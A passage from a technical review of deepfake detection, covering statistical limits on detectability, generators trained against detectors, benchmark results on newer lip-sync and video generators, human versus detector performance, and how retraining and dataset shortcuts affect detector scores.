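More samples from the same source also make detection easier. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* shows that as the number of samples grows, the TV between the whole collections approaches 1, provided the two sources differ at all. In the lip example, a fake with five independent moments would pass at all five only once in 32 times, and the best AUC would rise from 0.75 to 0.984. This is consistent with Sadasivan and colleagues' bound, which applies to whatever a detector receives, whether one moment or a whole collection. But neighbouring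 frames in real video are far from independent, so a ten-second clip provides much less evidence than 250 separate samples.

### What the bound leaves open

Using the bound to judge how detectable a generator is requires knowing its total variation distance from real data, which is very difficult to measure. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that this distance is hard to estimate from a limited number of samples even for text. They offer some evidence, partly from simulated data, that more advanced language models produce text closer to human writing. This evidence doesn't establish how close any video generator is to real video, or that the distance will keep shrinking towards zero.

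Test results can, however, show that a gap still exists. Turning the bound around gives

$$\text{TV}\ge1-\sqrt{2\,(1-\text{AUC})}$$

Cui and colleagues trained a speech generator against two detectors. In their test, AASIST's AUC of 0.8455 implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least about 0.44 between the real and fake recordings, subject to sampling error. Training had therefore weakened the detectors without making the fake speech closely match the real recordings. The difference may come from a shortcut in the dataset rather than from signs of forgery, because TV includes both.

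A failed detector gives no useful bound, because an AUC of 0.5 in the same formula gives a TV of at least 0, which is true of any generator. There could still be a large gap between RealGen's images and real photographs that GPT-5, with its 50% result, couldn't find. Effort's average scores don't show the size of the gap either, because calculating an AUC also requires scores for real photographs.

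The bound also applies to a generator's typical output. If a forger makes fifty versions of each clip and publishes the most convincing one, the published clips follow a different distribution, which may be closer to real media than the average output. A small TV doesn't make every fake hard to detect. If one fake in ten had a glaring fault and the rest were perfect, the TV would be roughly 0.1, but a detector could still catch the faulty ones with near certainty.

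### Frozen and retrained detectors

A frozen detector isn't updated during training, so a generator can keep exploiting its errors. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, a 2026 survey, describes reward hacking more generally, in which the score keeps rising while the pictures get worse, for instance through oversaturated colours. It adds that this often happens in "blind spots" where the reward model is uncertain. RealGen's gains on held-out judges suggest that reward hacking doesn't fully explain its scores, but they don't rule out that it contributed.

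The alternative is to alternate between training the generator and retraining the detector, as older systems did with their discriminators. Mao, Chen and colleagues do this for reinforcement learning in *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025). In one version, they compare the average reward of generated images with that of high-quality reference images. If the generated images start to score higher, they take this as a sign of reward hacking and retrain the reward model to tell the two apart. In another version, a small classifier on top of a general-purpose vision network learns to distinguish generated from reference images throughout training. In human evaluation, the resulting generator had a 72.4% win rate over the original for aesthetics.

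However, Mao and colleagues made their reference images with another generator, Qwen-Image, instead of using photographs, so the reward measures closeness to Qwen-Image's output. Training like this can make pictures more attractive without making them harder to distinguish from real ones. *AdvDMD* (2026) builds on the same idea with a discriminator that trains throughout and works on noisy, compressed images.

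In theory, retraining the detector makes the generator's task much harder. If the detector could learn any difference and always found the best way to separate real from fake, the generator would have to keep correcting its output until it matched real media completely, at a TV of 0. But actual detectors have limited capacity and data, and training eventually stops.

The two-feature example shows why capacity matters. A frozen detector that checks only the lips would already accept every fake as real, so training against it would not push the generator to change. Retraining the detector wouldn't help, because the lips alone look the same in real and fake videos. A detector that receives both lips and sound could learn the mismatch between them, and the generator would then have to remove that mismatch to pass.

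Retraining the detector isn't always better for a developer who cares about one cue. Wav2Lip's lip timing was better with a frozen sync network than with one that kept training, which seems to have started detecting flawed faces instead of bad timing. That change is useful for general realism, since the generator can learn to fix each new flaw the detector finds.

Training a generator on a detector's verdict can also improve the detector. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) steered an image generator towards pictures that a detector misclassified, while a separate term in the loss kept the pictures close to the generator's normal output. They then trained the detector on these pictures. Across seven benchmarks, average accuracy, with real and fake images weighted equally, rose by 14.6% for one type of detector and 6.5% for another.

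With the first type, two further rounds added only 1.3% and 0.7%. Cao and colleagues think later rounds mostly revisit similar pictures. The term that keeps pictures close to normal output may contribute to this, and a generator without it could have found other weaknesses. The benchmarks also contain images from many generators, so the small later gains measure how well the detector generalises, not whether the steered generator could still fool it.

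## How well detectors do on newer generators

Training a generator on a sync score or a detector's verdict weakens the cues that detectors use in the laboratory. Researchers measure how much detection has worsened in practice by running existing detectors on fakes from recent generators. The detectors' scores usually fall, often to about the level of guessing and sometimes far below it. The cause is harder to establish, because a new test usually changes the recordings, file formats and languages as well as the generators.

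In an early study, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues collected fakes that people had shared online in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Open-source video detectors had an AUC 50% lower on these fakes than on earlier benchmarks. The study doesn't show how much of the drop came from better generators. Later studies control more of the conditions.

### Lip-sync fakes with cloned and authentic speech

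*BabelFake*, from October 2026, has the most useful design for studying lip-sync cues. Its developers paid 496 consenting volunteers to record themselves on webcams at home, speaking English, German, French, Italian or Spanish. They made about 380,000 fakes from about 20,000 real clips, using four voice cloners and 11 video methods, eight of them from 2025 or 2026. They ran five of the video methods with both authentic and cloned speech, so researchers can change the speech while keeping the generator the same. The cloned speech repeats the words of the original recording in another volunteer's voice.

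SpeechForensics, which had never trained on these recordings, did best, with an overall AUC of 79.8%. In its developers' tests, it had reached 99.0% on FakeAVCeleb and 91.7% on KoDF. The table compares its AUC (%) for each video method with that of AVH-Align, which also uses AV-HuBERT features.

| Video method | Kind of fake | SpeechForensics, cloned speech | SpeechForensics, authentic speech | AVH-Align, cloned speech | AVH-Align, authentic speech |
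|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentSync | Lip-sync | 82.3 | 49.3 | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| KeySync | Lip-sync | 67.1 | 43.8 | 9.1 | 4.6 |
| MuseTalk | Lip-sync | 84.9 | 69.9 | 29.2 | 6.5 |
| AvatarForcing | Portrait animation | 85.5 | 75.7 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| PersonaLive | Portrait animation | 97.0 | 87.7 | 33.7 | 19.1 |
| HunyuanPortrait | Portrait animation | – | 69.7 | – | 35.6 |
| UniAVGen | Portrait animation | – | 78.2 | – | 28.8 |
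| CanonSwap | Face swap | – | 80.2 | – | 36.0 |
| Deep-Live-Cam | Face swap | – | 72.7 | – | 39.4 |
| HiFiFace | Face swap | – | 63.6 | – | 9.9 |
| InSwapper | Face swap | – | 71.0 | – | 9.3 |

SpeechForensics did worse with authentic speech than with cloned speech on all five methods that allow the comparison. On LatentSync, its score fell from 82.3% with cloned speech to 49.3% with authentic speech, which is no better than guessing. The 82.3% may be slightly too high, since the separate results for the four voice cloners average 79.4%, but the drop is about 30 points either way.

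BabelFake's developers suggest that cloned speech lowers the quality of the generated picture. This has some support, because detectors that ignore the sound also did worse on fakes with authentic speech. On LatentSync, the average AUC of two such detectors fell from 74.7% with cloned speech to 60.3% with authentic speech. SpeechForensics' AUC fell about twice as much, so the match between lips and sound probably changed too.

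The difference may come from how much the rest of the face helps the generator predict the lips. BabelFake's developers describe the authentic-speech fakes as preserving the original audio. If that means each clip's own soundtrack, the cheeks and jaw already match the words, and Li and colleagues found that LatentSync's model can predict the lips from them. Cloned speech has different timing, so the rest of the face no longer helps. In that case, 49.3% is close to the detector's worst case, and it is less relevant to forgeries that make someone appear to say something new, which would need cloned speech or rearranged pieces of real recordings.

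The comparison doesn't show whether sync losses caused the low scores, because the generators can't be cleanly divided into those with and without one. BabelFake describes 11 video methods and mentions SyncNet supervision only for LatentSync. For KeySync it mentions a mask that keeps the old expression from leaking into the new mouth, and for UniAVGen the links between its audio and video halves, but neither detail establishes what the training loss contained. LatentSync was still fairly detectable with cloned speech despite its sync loss, and SpeechForensics scored only 63.6% on HiFiFace, a face-swap method that doesn't need one.

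### Why AVH-Align ranked fakes above real clips

AVH-Align's overall AUC on BabelFake was 18.5%, meaning that it rated a random fake as better aligned than a random real clip in about four comparisons out of five. In *From Talking to Singing*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) retrained AVH-Align on real talking clips and tested it on TalkingHeadBench, a 2025 collection of fakes from diffusion models. Its AUC there was 82.3%, so it usually rated real clips as better aligned than fakes.

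One possible cause is that the fakes were too well synchronised. Wav2Lip's fakes had beaten real video on SyncNet's score, and AVH-Align's lowest results on BabelFake include those for all three lip-sync systems with authentic speech. But this doesn't explain why AVH-Align scored only between 9.3% and 39.4% on the face swaps, which largely keep the original lip timing. SpeechForensics, which uses features from the same network, ranked most of these fakes correctly.

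Recording delays would explain the difference between the two detectors. If a webcam stores the sound a tenth of a second late, for example, AVH-Align finds a poor match in the real clip because it compares each video frame with the sound at the same moment. A lip-sync generator removes the delay by redrawing the mouth to follow the late sound, so the fake matches better than the original recording. SpeechForensics tries several offsets and keeps the best match, so the delay hardly affects it.

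A face swap, however, should keep the original video's delay. Real and fake would then match equally badly and the AUC would be near 50%, well above what AVH-Align scored. Something else must have separated the swaps from the originals, possibly something related to the software used to make them. HiFiFace and InSwapper are different models, but BabelFake ran both through the same software library, FaceFusion. In the table, AVH-Align scored 9.9% and 9.3% on these two, compared with 36.0% and 39.4% on the swaps made with other software. Another version of AVH-Align, trained on labelled fakes from the dataset AV-Deepfake1M, scored higher on the FaceFusion swaps instead, with about 78% on both and about 50% on the other two.

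Two unrelated models are unlikely to get such similar scores by chance in both versions. The shared software probably left its own trace, perhaps by changing frame timing when it saved the file. Some webcam recordings had unevenly spaced frames, which makes this more plausible.

BabelFake's developers offer a different explanation, that AV-Deepfake1M consists largely of clips with short edits, which prepare a detector poorly for complete fakes. That could apply to the version of AVH-Align trained on labels, which scored 41.3% overall. It can't directly explain the 18.5%, because the version with that result learned only from real videos. Those videos could still have prepared it poorly for webcam footage.

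Recording and file handling seem to be a large part of the cause, and unusually clean lip timing may also contribute for the lip-sync fakes. Two fairly simple checks would help settle this: correcting the delay in every clip before scoring it, and passing real clips through each generator's software without altering the face to see whether AVH-Align's scores rise.

### Older detectors on Sora 2

The fakes in BabelFake all start from a recording or photograph of the person shown. In *ExposeAnyone*, Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik (2026) tested detectors on clips from Sora 2, which generated the whole scene and the voice together. They used its Cameo feature, which let users generate videos of people who had made their likeness available. They took real eight-second clips of three well-known people from the web, had one model describe a frame and another transcribe the speech, and gave both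 texts to Sora 2. The fakes therefore resemble the real clips in setting and wording. The test had 36 real and 36 fake clips.

The table compares the average AUC on four older benchmarks, mostly of face swaps and reenactments, with the average for the three people in the Sora 2 test.

| Detector | What it examines | Older benchmarks | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | Video without sound | 91.0% | 48.6% |
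| AltFreezing | Video without sound | 90.3% | 27.3% |
| Effort | Single frames | 89.7% | 67.8% |
| LipForensics | Mouth movement without sound | 88.9% | 46.3% |
| SpeechForensics | Lips and sound | 77.9% | 61.1% |
| AVAD | Timing of lips and sound | 60.0% | 8.3% |

With so few clips, luck could account for some of these results. For a detector that only guesses, the standard error of the AUC with $m$ real and $n$ fake clips is

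$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

With 12 real and 12 fake clips per person, chance typically shifts a guessing detector's score by 12 percentage points for one person and about 7 for the average of three. Such a detector could easily average between 36% and 64%. LipForensics, DFD-FCG and SpeechForensics all fall inside that range, so the test can't show that any of them is better or worse than guessing on Sora 2. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 12 real clips of each person come from only four videos. Even so, the scores of the first four detectors in the table fell too far for luck to explain, except perhaps for Effort, which scored 85.4% on one person and 56.9% on another.

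AltFreezing and AVAD scored well below the range. AVAD's 8.3% looks like a second case of fakes with suspiciously good timing. For one of the three people, AVAD rated every fake as more normal than every real clip. A constant recording delay can't be the reason, since AVAD tolerates one, but real clips from the web may contain edits and uneven frame timing that generated clips lack. Face X-ray, which looks for the edge where a forger has blended in a face, scored 22.9%. Both Face X-ray and AltFreezing ignore the sound, so something besides lip timing must also have made the real clips look worse than the fakes.

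Face X-ray would also be expected to fail because Sora 2 doesn't blend anything into existing footage. Other detectors trained on altered footage may fail for the same reason. B-Free, a detector built for fully generated images, scored 71.3%. Shiohara and colleagues' own detector, which learns how a particular person talks, scored 94.4%.

### Other joint models, newer faces and singing

Training a detector on one joint audio-video model seems to help it little with the next. In *MVAD*, Hu, Diao and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of generated video with sound that covers models released as late as 2026. They trained six detectors on Sora 2 clips and tested them on Kling 3.0, Vidu Q2 and Seedance 2.0. The best, LipFD, averaged 66% accuracy. AVFF averaged 45% and AVH-Align 32%, both worse than chance.

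These figures cover general video, including animals, objects and cartoons, where a detector designed for lips may have nothing to examine. The real test clips also came from different collections than the real training clips, so unfamiliar real video could have caused some of the errors. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, which Hu and colleagues fixed at 0.5. The results are good evidence that these detectors don't transfer to new joint models without modification, but weak evidence about lip timing.

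Detectors vary widely in how much accuracy they lose on newer talking-head generators. In Liu and colleagues' tests, AVH-Align fell from 93.0% on FakeAVCeleb to 82.3% on TalkingHeadBench, while LipFD, tested with its released weights, fell from 77.0% to 49.2%. A detector that compares lips with sound can therefore keep most of its accuracy on faces from fairly recent generators.

*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten detectors on five-second silent clips from ten face generators, including Microsoft's VASA-1. The best detector, UCF, had an average AUC of 72.5%. On a generator called AniFaceDiff, no detector exceeded 56.1%. Since the clips were silent, better lip timing can't have caused these low scores, so detectors also lose accuracy on newer fakes for reasons unrelated to sync training.

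Detectors can fail when the content changes from talking to singing, even if the generator stays the same. Liu and colleagues collected real singing videos of 80 people from YouTube and made 3,000 singing fakes with three generators. AVH-Align scored 37.4% on them, and AVAD and LipFD scored close to 50%. To test whether the singing or the generators caused the low scores, the team then used a single generator, MEMO, to make 500 talking and 500 singing fakes of the same people. AVH-Align's AUC was 88.0% on talking and 42.4% on singing.

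MEMO didn't improve between the two sets, so the cause is the singing. Held notes and backing music loosen the link between lips and sound in real video too, and many performers in music videos mime to a studio recording. A detector trained to treat a close match between lips and sound as a sign of real speech will therefore rate real singing as more likely to be fake. Retraining AVH-Align on real singing raised its AUC on the singing fakes to only 63.5%.

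### How people compare

For BabelFake, 51 fluent speakers also rated clips on a four-point scale from real to fake. They rated 87.6% of the real videos as real or probably real, compared with 66.7% of the LatentSync fakes with authentic speech and only 26.9% of those with cloned speech. The fakes with authentic speech were therefore harder to detect for both the viewers and SpeechForensics. Viewers still did somewhat better than guessing on them, doubting a third of these fakes and about an eighth of the real clips, although they rated only 30 of these fakes.

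Across all the video methods, those that fooled viewers more often also tended to be harder for audio-visual detectors to catch, but the relationship was loose (a correlation of −0.48). Viewers took CanonSwap's face swaps for real half the time, while three audio-visual detectors averaged an AUC of about 76% on them, so a fake that convinces people may still have flaws that software can measure.

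People sometimes outperform detectors. In Hasan and colleagues' study, 271 people rated the same silent clips as the ten detectors. The people's AUC averaged 93.1%, about 20 points above the best detector's. On AniFaceDiff clips, where the detectors were nearly useless, the people's AUC was 99.4%.

That comparison overstates how well an individual viewer detects fakes. Each person rated 20 clips from a pool of 320, and Hasan and colleagues averaged the roughly 17 ratings for each clip before calculating the AUC. Averaging cancels out many individual mistakes, so 93.1% is the AUC of a small crowd. On a group of the most advanced generators, including VASA-1, the crowd's AUC was 91.4%, but it caught only 47.5% of the fakes at the chosen threshold. It flagged no real clips at that threshold, so a less cautious one would have caught more fakes. Most participants had also used AI tools, and those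 with more experience made fewer errors.

Some specialists, who can examine a file for hours with many tools, report the same trend. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, helped develop the closed-lips and lip-reading checks for deepfakes. A New York Times report of June 14, 2026, quoted in 虎嗅网's *全球顶尖深伪专家法里德不再相信自己的眼睛* (2026), says that he stopped trusting his own eyes over the previous six months and recently failed tests he had set himself. Farid also said that deepfakes now evade tools he created, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

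This is one expert's experience, and the clips that governments, journalists and police send him are probably harder than average. 虎嗅网 reports that Farid can still identify most deepfakes, but that an expert can handle little more than ten cases a day. The immediate limit on forensic analysis may therefore be time as much as accuracy.

In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (October 2026), Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. If half the clips checked by the detector in the earlier example were fake, about 95% of its alarms would be correct, instead of 15%. But by "fake" he may mean much more than deepfakes of people.

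### Separating sync training from other causes

Researchers can easily isolate the effect of compression by changing it while keeping the fakes the same. Shiohara and colleagues took the clips in an older dataset, IDForge, and damaged them in seven ways at five strengths. Severe video compression lowered AltFreezing's AUC by 36.7 points. Its AUC fell by 63 points on Sora 2, so differences in compression could in principle account for more than half of a drop that might otherwise be attributed to better generators.

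In a similar test by Liu and colleagues on TalkingHeadBench, AVH-Align's AUC fell from 82.3% on the original clips to an average of 43.2% across six kinds of damage. One of the six was inverting the colours, which rarely happens to shared videos, so the average probably overstates the effect of ordinary uploading.

Hu and colleagues' results for joint models don't support their claim that H.264, a common form of video compression, was the most harmful change they tried. LipFD's accuracy stayed at 66% after compression, and AVFF's rose slightly. Random noise was far more harmful to AVFF, cutting the share of fakes it caught from 48% to 1%. But both detectors' accuracy on these models was already too low to fall much, so the test doesn't show that compression is harmless to a detector that works.

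BabelFake provides the best evidence on language because its developers used the same recording procedure and video methods for every language. SpeechForensics ranged from 77.5% on Italian to 83.8% on Spanish, with English at 81.0%. No language was hardest for every detector. A detector trained on the mostly English dataset DeepSpeak did 8 points worse on French than on English, so the training data matters. All five languages are European, so the results may not hold for Mandarin or Arabic. SpeechForensics also scored 6.4 points lower on non-white participants than on white ones, about the same as its gap between Italian and Spanish. These differences are much smaller than the 30-point drop on LatentSync when authentic speech replaced cloned speech.

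None of these studies isolates the effect of sync training. BabelFake's generators differ in design, age and training data as well as in their losses. Sora 2 differs from the older fakes in almost every way, and OpenAI hasn't published its training losses. The clearest evidence about sync training is still Liang and colleagues' result on Wav2Lip. SpeechForensics failed there only in its five-frame version, which is closest to the network used to train Wav2Lip. However, they had no copy of Wav2Lip trained without its sync loss for comparison.

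A direct test would be fairly easy because Li and colleagues have already trained LatentSync with and without its sync loss. Someone could use both versions to redraw the same clips with the same speech, save the files in the same way, and run SpeechForensics and AVH-Align on the results. Any difference in AUC would then come from the loss. Cui and colleagues made this kind of before-and-after comparison for synthetic speech, but nobody appears to have published one for lip-sync video.

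## What retraining a detector recovers

The detectors that did badly on BabelFake had not been trained on its fakes. A developer who can get samples from a new generator can add them to the training data, which usually restores the detector's scores on that generator. Catching fakes from generators outside the training data is a harder test for the retrained detector.

### Training on a benchmark's own fakes

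FakeAVCeleb looks almost solved when detectors are trained on its own real and fake clips. *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes* lists ten such detectors, and seven have an AUC of at least 98%. A version of AVH-Align trained on the labelled fakes in AV-Deepfake1M scores 100.0% on that dataset. Retraining doesn't always work this well. The detector Effort still flagged many real images as fake after Ding and colleagues retrained it.

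Retraining a detector often improves detection only on the benchmark that supplied the fakes. In *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026) trained the same image detector separately on five face datasets and tested each version on 15.

| Training dataset | AUC on the same dataset | Average AUC on the other 14 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeak v1 | 99.9% | 82.0% |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 99.6% | 67.6% |
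| FFIW | 99.4% | 81.5% |
| FaceForensics++ | 96.9% | 88.8% |
| Celeb-DF++ | 95.3% | 74.5% |

The version trained on DeepSpeak v2 scored 31.6% on one collection of face swaps, well below chance. Training on one benchmark's fakes therefore restores the detector's ability to detect those fakes and perhaps similar ones.

### What more varied training data buys

A developer can also train a detector on many generators at once. In *Scaling Laws for Deepfake Detection*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps. They built a dataset, ScaleDF, with 5.8 million real face images from 51 sources and 8.8 million fakes from 102 generators. They trained an ordinary image classifier on random subsets of 46 of the real sources and 88 of the generators, then averaged its AUC over seven test sets: six older benchmarks and ScaleDF's held-out generators.

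The error, measured as 1 minus the AUC, fell as a power law, meaning that each doubling of variety cut it by the same percentage. With $N_{\text{fake}}$ generators or $N_{\text{real}}$ real sources in the training data, the fitted formulas are

$$1-\text{AUC}=0.618\,N_{\text{fake}}^{-0.375}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\text{AUC}=0.729\,N_{\text{real}}^{-0.476}$$

Each formula gives the error as one quantity varies, with all the available data used for the other. Doubling the number of generators cuts the error by 23% ($2^{-0.375}\approx0.77$), and doubling the number of real sources cuts it by 28%, so collecting more kinds of real footage helps at least as much as collecting more kinds of fake footage.

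The first formula gives these values:

| Generators in the training data | AUC from the formula | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 74.9% | |
| 22 | 80.6% | 5.8 points |
| 44 | 85.0% | 4.4 points |
| 88 | 88.5% | 3.4 points |
| 176 | 91.1% | 2.6 points |
| 352 | 93.1% | 2.0 points |

The measured AUC with all 88 generators was 88.6%, close to the formula's value. The last two rows extrapolate beyond the data. Doubling from 11 to 22 generators adds 5.8 points, while doubling from 88 to 176 adds 2.6. Halving the error takes more than six times as many generators. Wang and colleagues estimate that an average AUC of 95% would need about 700 generators. The formula gives 94.7% at 700 and reaches 95% at about 820.

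Adding more images from the same generators hardly helps. Training on only a tenth of the fake images lowered the AUC from 88.6% to 87.6%. A separate formula relating AUC to the number of images from the same sources levels off at 88.8%.

The best evidence that detectors can keep up is the AUC of 96.8% on ScaleDF's held-out generators, which include GPT-Image-1 and were not adapted from any in the training set. But Wang and colleagues produced and processed the training and test fakes in much the same way, which may have made the test easier. On the six older benchmarks, the AUC ranged from 79.3% to 98.0%.

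Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that generators aren't interchangeable, although the formulas also treat them that way. When they removed FaceForensics++, which supplied four generators and one real source, the average AUC fell by 1.7 points, while the formulas predict a loss of about 0.3. The score on the older Celeb-DF fell from 91.5% to 86.8%, but scores on the newest benchmarks barely changed. Apparently a detector needs training on fakes similar to the ones it has to detect. They conclude that a detector trained this way may not handle future generators that work very differently.

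ScaleDF's classifier works on still images, taking three frames from each video, so it can't use sound or lip timing. The power law is evidence that varied data improves image detection, but it doesn't show that retraining restores the lip-timing cue.

Similar laws hold for speech. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Huang, Mao and Qian (2025) trained detectors on fakes made from up to eight collections of recordings or with up to 16 speech generators, and tested them on ten other datasets. The detectors' combined error measure fell as a power law with the number of collections and with the number of generators. Variety again mattered more than volume. Using only 2,500 samples from each of the 16 generators gave the best overall result, although 40,000 were available from each.

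Training on a pool of many existing datasets, 6,400 hours in all, gave an average error of 3.29% at the threshold where the false-alarm and miss rates are equal. Limiting each combination of source and generator to 500 fakes cut the training data to about 200 hours and lowered the error to 2.77%.

In *Scaling Laws in Model Fine-tuning for Audio DeepFake Detection*, larger detectors kept improving on speech like their training data but improved much less on unfamiliar speech generators and languages. Even at the largest scale, they still performed worse on these.

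### Real video and self-made fakes

The rival approach uses no generator. Researchers take real footage, damage it in ways that imitate forgery, and train a detector to tell the damaged copy from the original. Both versions show the same person in the same room, so the detector has fewer accidental differences to learn. Researchers also don't have to wait for samples from a new generator.

The basic imitation for pictures is the self-blended image. It takes a face, changes a copy slightly, and pastes the copy back over the original. At each pixel, the result is

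$$I=M\,F+(1-M)\,B$$

where $F$ is the altered face, $B$ is the original picture and $M$ is a mask that runs from 1 inside the face to 0 outside it. If the altered face has a brightness of 110 at some point on the edge, the original has 100 and the mask is 0.5, the blended pixel has 105. The pasted area leaves a faint seam like the one in many face swaps.

Yermakov and colleagues trained their detector, BlenD, on 25,000 real face images from ScaleDF and the same number of self-blended copies. It reached a mean AUC of 91.3% across 15 datasets. GenD, the best earlier detector in the comparison, was trained on 112,000 frames from FaceForensics++ and reached 90.4%. Yermakov and colleagues used 4,474 fake videos to choose which version of BlenD to keep, but not to train it. Training took only 20 hours on one graphics processor.

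A repeat of the five-dataset experiment used self-blended copies in place of each dataset's own fakes. For four of the five datasets, the average AUC on the other 14 datasets rose from 67.6–82.0% to 89.6–91.7%. For the fifth, FaceForensics++, it fell from 88.8% to 87.6%.

*SAVe* (Shahzad, Hashmi and colleagues, 2026) also uses sound. Three of its four parts look for blending in the whole face, the lips and the lower face. The fourth uses AVH-Align's method to check lip timing. SAVe averages the four results.

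When Shahzad and colleagues trained SAVe on FakeAVCeleb's real videos, it had an AUC of 99% on that dataset's lip-sync fakes. Trained and tested on LipSyncTIMIT, which has lip-sync fakes from five generators, it scored 96%. Under heavy compression, its score fell to 77%, although the timing check alone still scored 98%. The three picture checks scored about 48%, no better than guessing, so averaging them in lowered the combined score.

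These tests are also fairly easy, because the real training videos came from the same dataset as the test videos. The timing check scored 85% when trained on LipSyncTIMIT and tested on FakeAVCeleb. Shahzad and colleagues report no cross-dataset result for the complete system.

AVPF, the method in *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes*, imitates timing errors as well as seams. One kind of imitation blends in the face from two frames earlier or later, for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Another shifts part of the sound by 0.02 to 0.05 seconds. A third replaces one frame and its sound with a similar moment from elsewhere in the clip, so picture and sound still match but no longer follow smoothly from the moment before. A classifier using AV-HuBERT features then learns to distinguish the altered clips from the originals.

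Trained on 50,000 real samples, AVPF averaged 94.9% on FakeAVCeleb, AV-Deepfake1M and AVLips, compared with 88.2% for AVH-Align and 86.5% for SpeechForensics. The average fell to 81.2% without the shifted faces and to 90.9% without the replaced frames. The imitations also have to be subtle, since shifting the face by three frames instead of two lowered the score by 2.3 points.

On the newer fakes in TalkingHeadBench, AVPF scored 77.8% and AVH-Align 28.5%. But the version of AVH-Align that Liu and colleagues retrained scored 82.3% on the same benchmark. The two tests may have used differently prepared clips, so it isn't clear how much of AVPF's advantage comes from its imitations.

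Developers can train a detector on both labelled fakes and imitations. AVH-Align scored 57.7% on AV-Deepfake1M when trained on FakeAVCeleb's labelled fakes, and 73.2% when AVPF's imitations were added to the same training data.

### Silence, seams and image width

Some of these gains come from shortcuts, and researchers can measure how much by removing the shortcut and testing again.

FakeAVCeleb is one of the two datasets in which Smeu and colleagues found an opening silence that could be used to identify fakes. Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025), in *DeepFake Doctor*, found this silence in every category of fake with a cloned voice. They trained a simple audio-visual detector without the fakes that pair real video with a cloned voice, then tested it on those fakes with and without the opening silence.

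| How training took 16 frames from each clip | AUC with the silence | AUC without the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive frames, fixed start | 100.0% | 53.7% |
| Spaced frames, fixed start | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Consecutive frames, random start | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| Spaced frames, random start | 99.3% | 98.5% |

In the first row, the detector's score drops from perfect to almost chance when the silence is removed. Starting each training sample at a random point usually skips the silence, so the detector has to learn another cue, and its score then barely depends on the silence. The detector could evidently have learned a better cue from the start, but the silence was easier to learn. The 98.5% score is still weak evidence of how well the detector would work on other voice cloners, because all of FakeAVCeleb's cloned speech comes from one program.

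AV-Deepfake1M has the same fault. The detector MRDF-CE had a published AUC of 97.8% on that dataset, but a retrained copy scored 50.1% on trimmed clips. Some of that drop could come from the retraining. The labelled version of AVH-Align fell from 100.0% to 83.1% on AV-Deepfake1M but stayed at 99.2% on FakeAVCeleb. AVPF scored 94.9% on trimmed clips, and its training fakes start with the same silence as their originals, so this shortcut can't explain its score.

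The seam around a pasted face is a less clear-cut case, because face swapping leaves seams but ordinary editing can too. Yermakov and colleagues tested how much detectors depend on seams by adding self-blended images to the FaceForensics++ training data. Labelling these images as fake raised the mean AUC from 89.3% to 91.1%. Labelling them as real, which trains the detector to ignore seams, lowered it to 82.8%. The detector therefore relies heavily on seams, but it must also use other cues, since 82.8% is well above chance.

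In another test, real faces were brightened by 10% and pasted back with a sharp edge. GenD separated these pictures from evenly brightened real ones with an AUC above 96%, although neither set was edited with AI. With a blurred edge, the brightness change had to reach 60% for a similar score. Someone who lightens a face in a photo editor could therefore set off the detector.

BlenD also depends on the seam left when a new region is pasted into the frame. On fakes in DeepSpeak v2, it scored 98.0% for the lip-sync system Diff2Lip and 88.4% for LatentSync, which both paste in a new region, but only 62.3% for MEMO and 55.0% for LivePortrait, which don't. A sync loss doesn't hide the seam, so BlenD is useful against lip-sync fakes whose timing is good. Like Face X-ray, it is much less useful against a model such as Sora 2.

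Image size is the most extreme shortcut. Pandey (2026) found in *Déjà VAE* that all 14,863 real images in Chameleon, the web collection used to test OmniAID, are 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 generated images is. A program that checked only the width would catch 99.99% of the fakes with no false alarms.

Pandey then resized and re-saved the fakes to match the real images. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, SimLBR, a detector trained on 162,000 generated images, detected 84.0% of the original fakes and 75.8% of the matched ones. Most of this drop came from the processing rather than the loss of the size shortcut. A control that applied similar processing but left the sizes different lowered SimLBR's detection rate by 5.8 points, and removing the size difference as well lowered it by another 2.4. Detectors that resize every image before classifying it retain little information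 about its original width.

A drop in score after a correction like this therefore does not prove that the detector used a shortcut, because the correction may also damage real evidence. The silence result is stronger evidence, since random starting points removed the dependence on silence and kept most of the score.

### How quickly developers can update, and how long an update lasts

Developers can retrain a detector on a new generator's fakes only after collecting enough of them. In *Venus-DeFakerOne*, Ant Group's GuangJian Team (2026) automates much of this collection for images. When a new generator appears, a software agent calls it, chooses prompts and source pictures, and produces batches of fakes for training. Another part of the system analyzes the detector's mistakes and requests similar examples. The team does not report how many days pass between a generator's release and a working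 detector update.

Retraining a detector requires access to the generator's output. If the generator is private, its fakes are unavailable until they circulate, often without reliable labels. Even public access may not be enough. *DF26* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,691 generated and real videos, but the terms of the video service Higgsfield allow researchers to use the videos made with closed generators only for testing, not training. Forgers, meanwhile, can use a new generator on the day it comes out.

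Self-made fakes avoid the wait, but they help only if the new generator makes an error that someone has thought to imitate. They can also raise false alarms. Pandey trained a detector on real photos and copies that had passed through an image generator's compression step, which smooths them slightly. Pandey also included blurred real photos, labelled as real, so that the detector wouldn't treat every soft photo as fake. Without the blurred photos, one version caught 8.6 percentage points more of the fakes, but its false-positive rate on slightly blurred real photos rose from 4.0% to 39.9%. In a set of 100 fakes and 9,900 slightly blurred real photos, that version would catch about nine more fakes and raise about 3,550 more false alarms.

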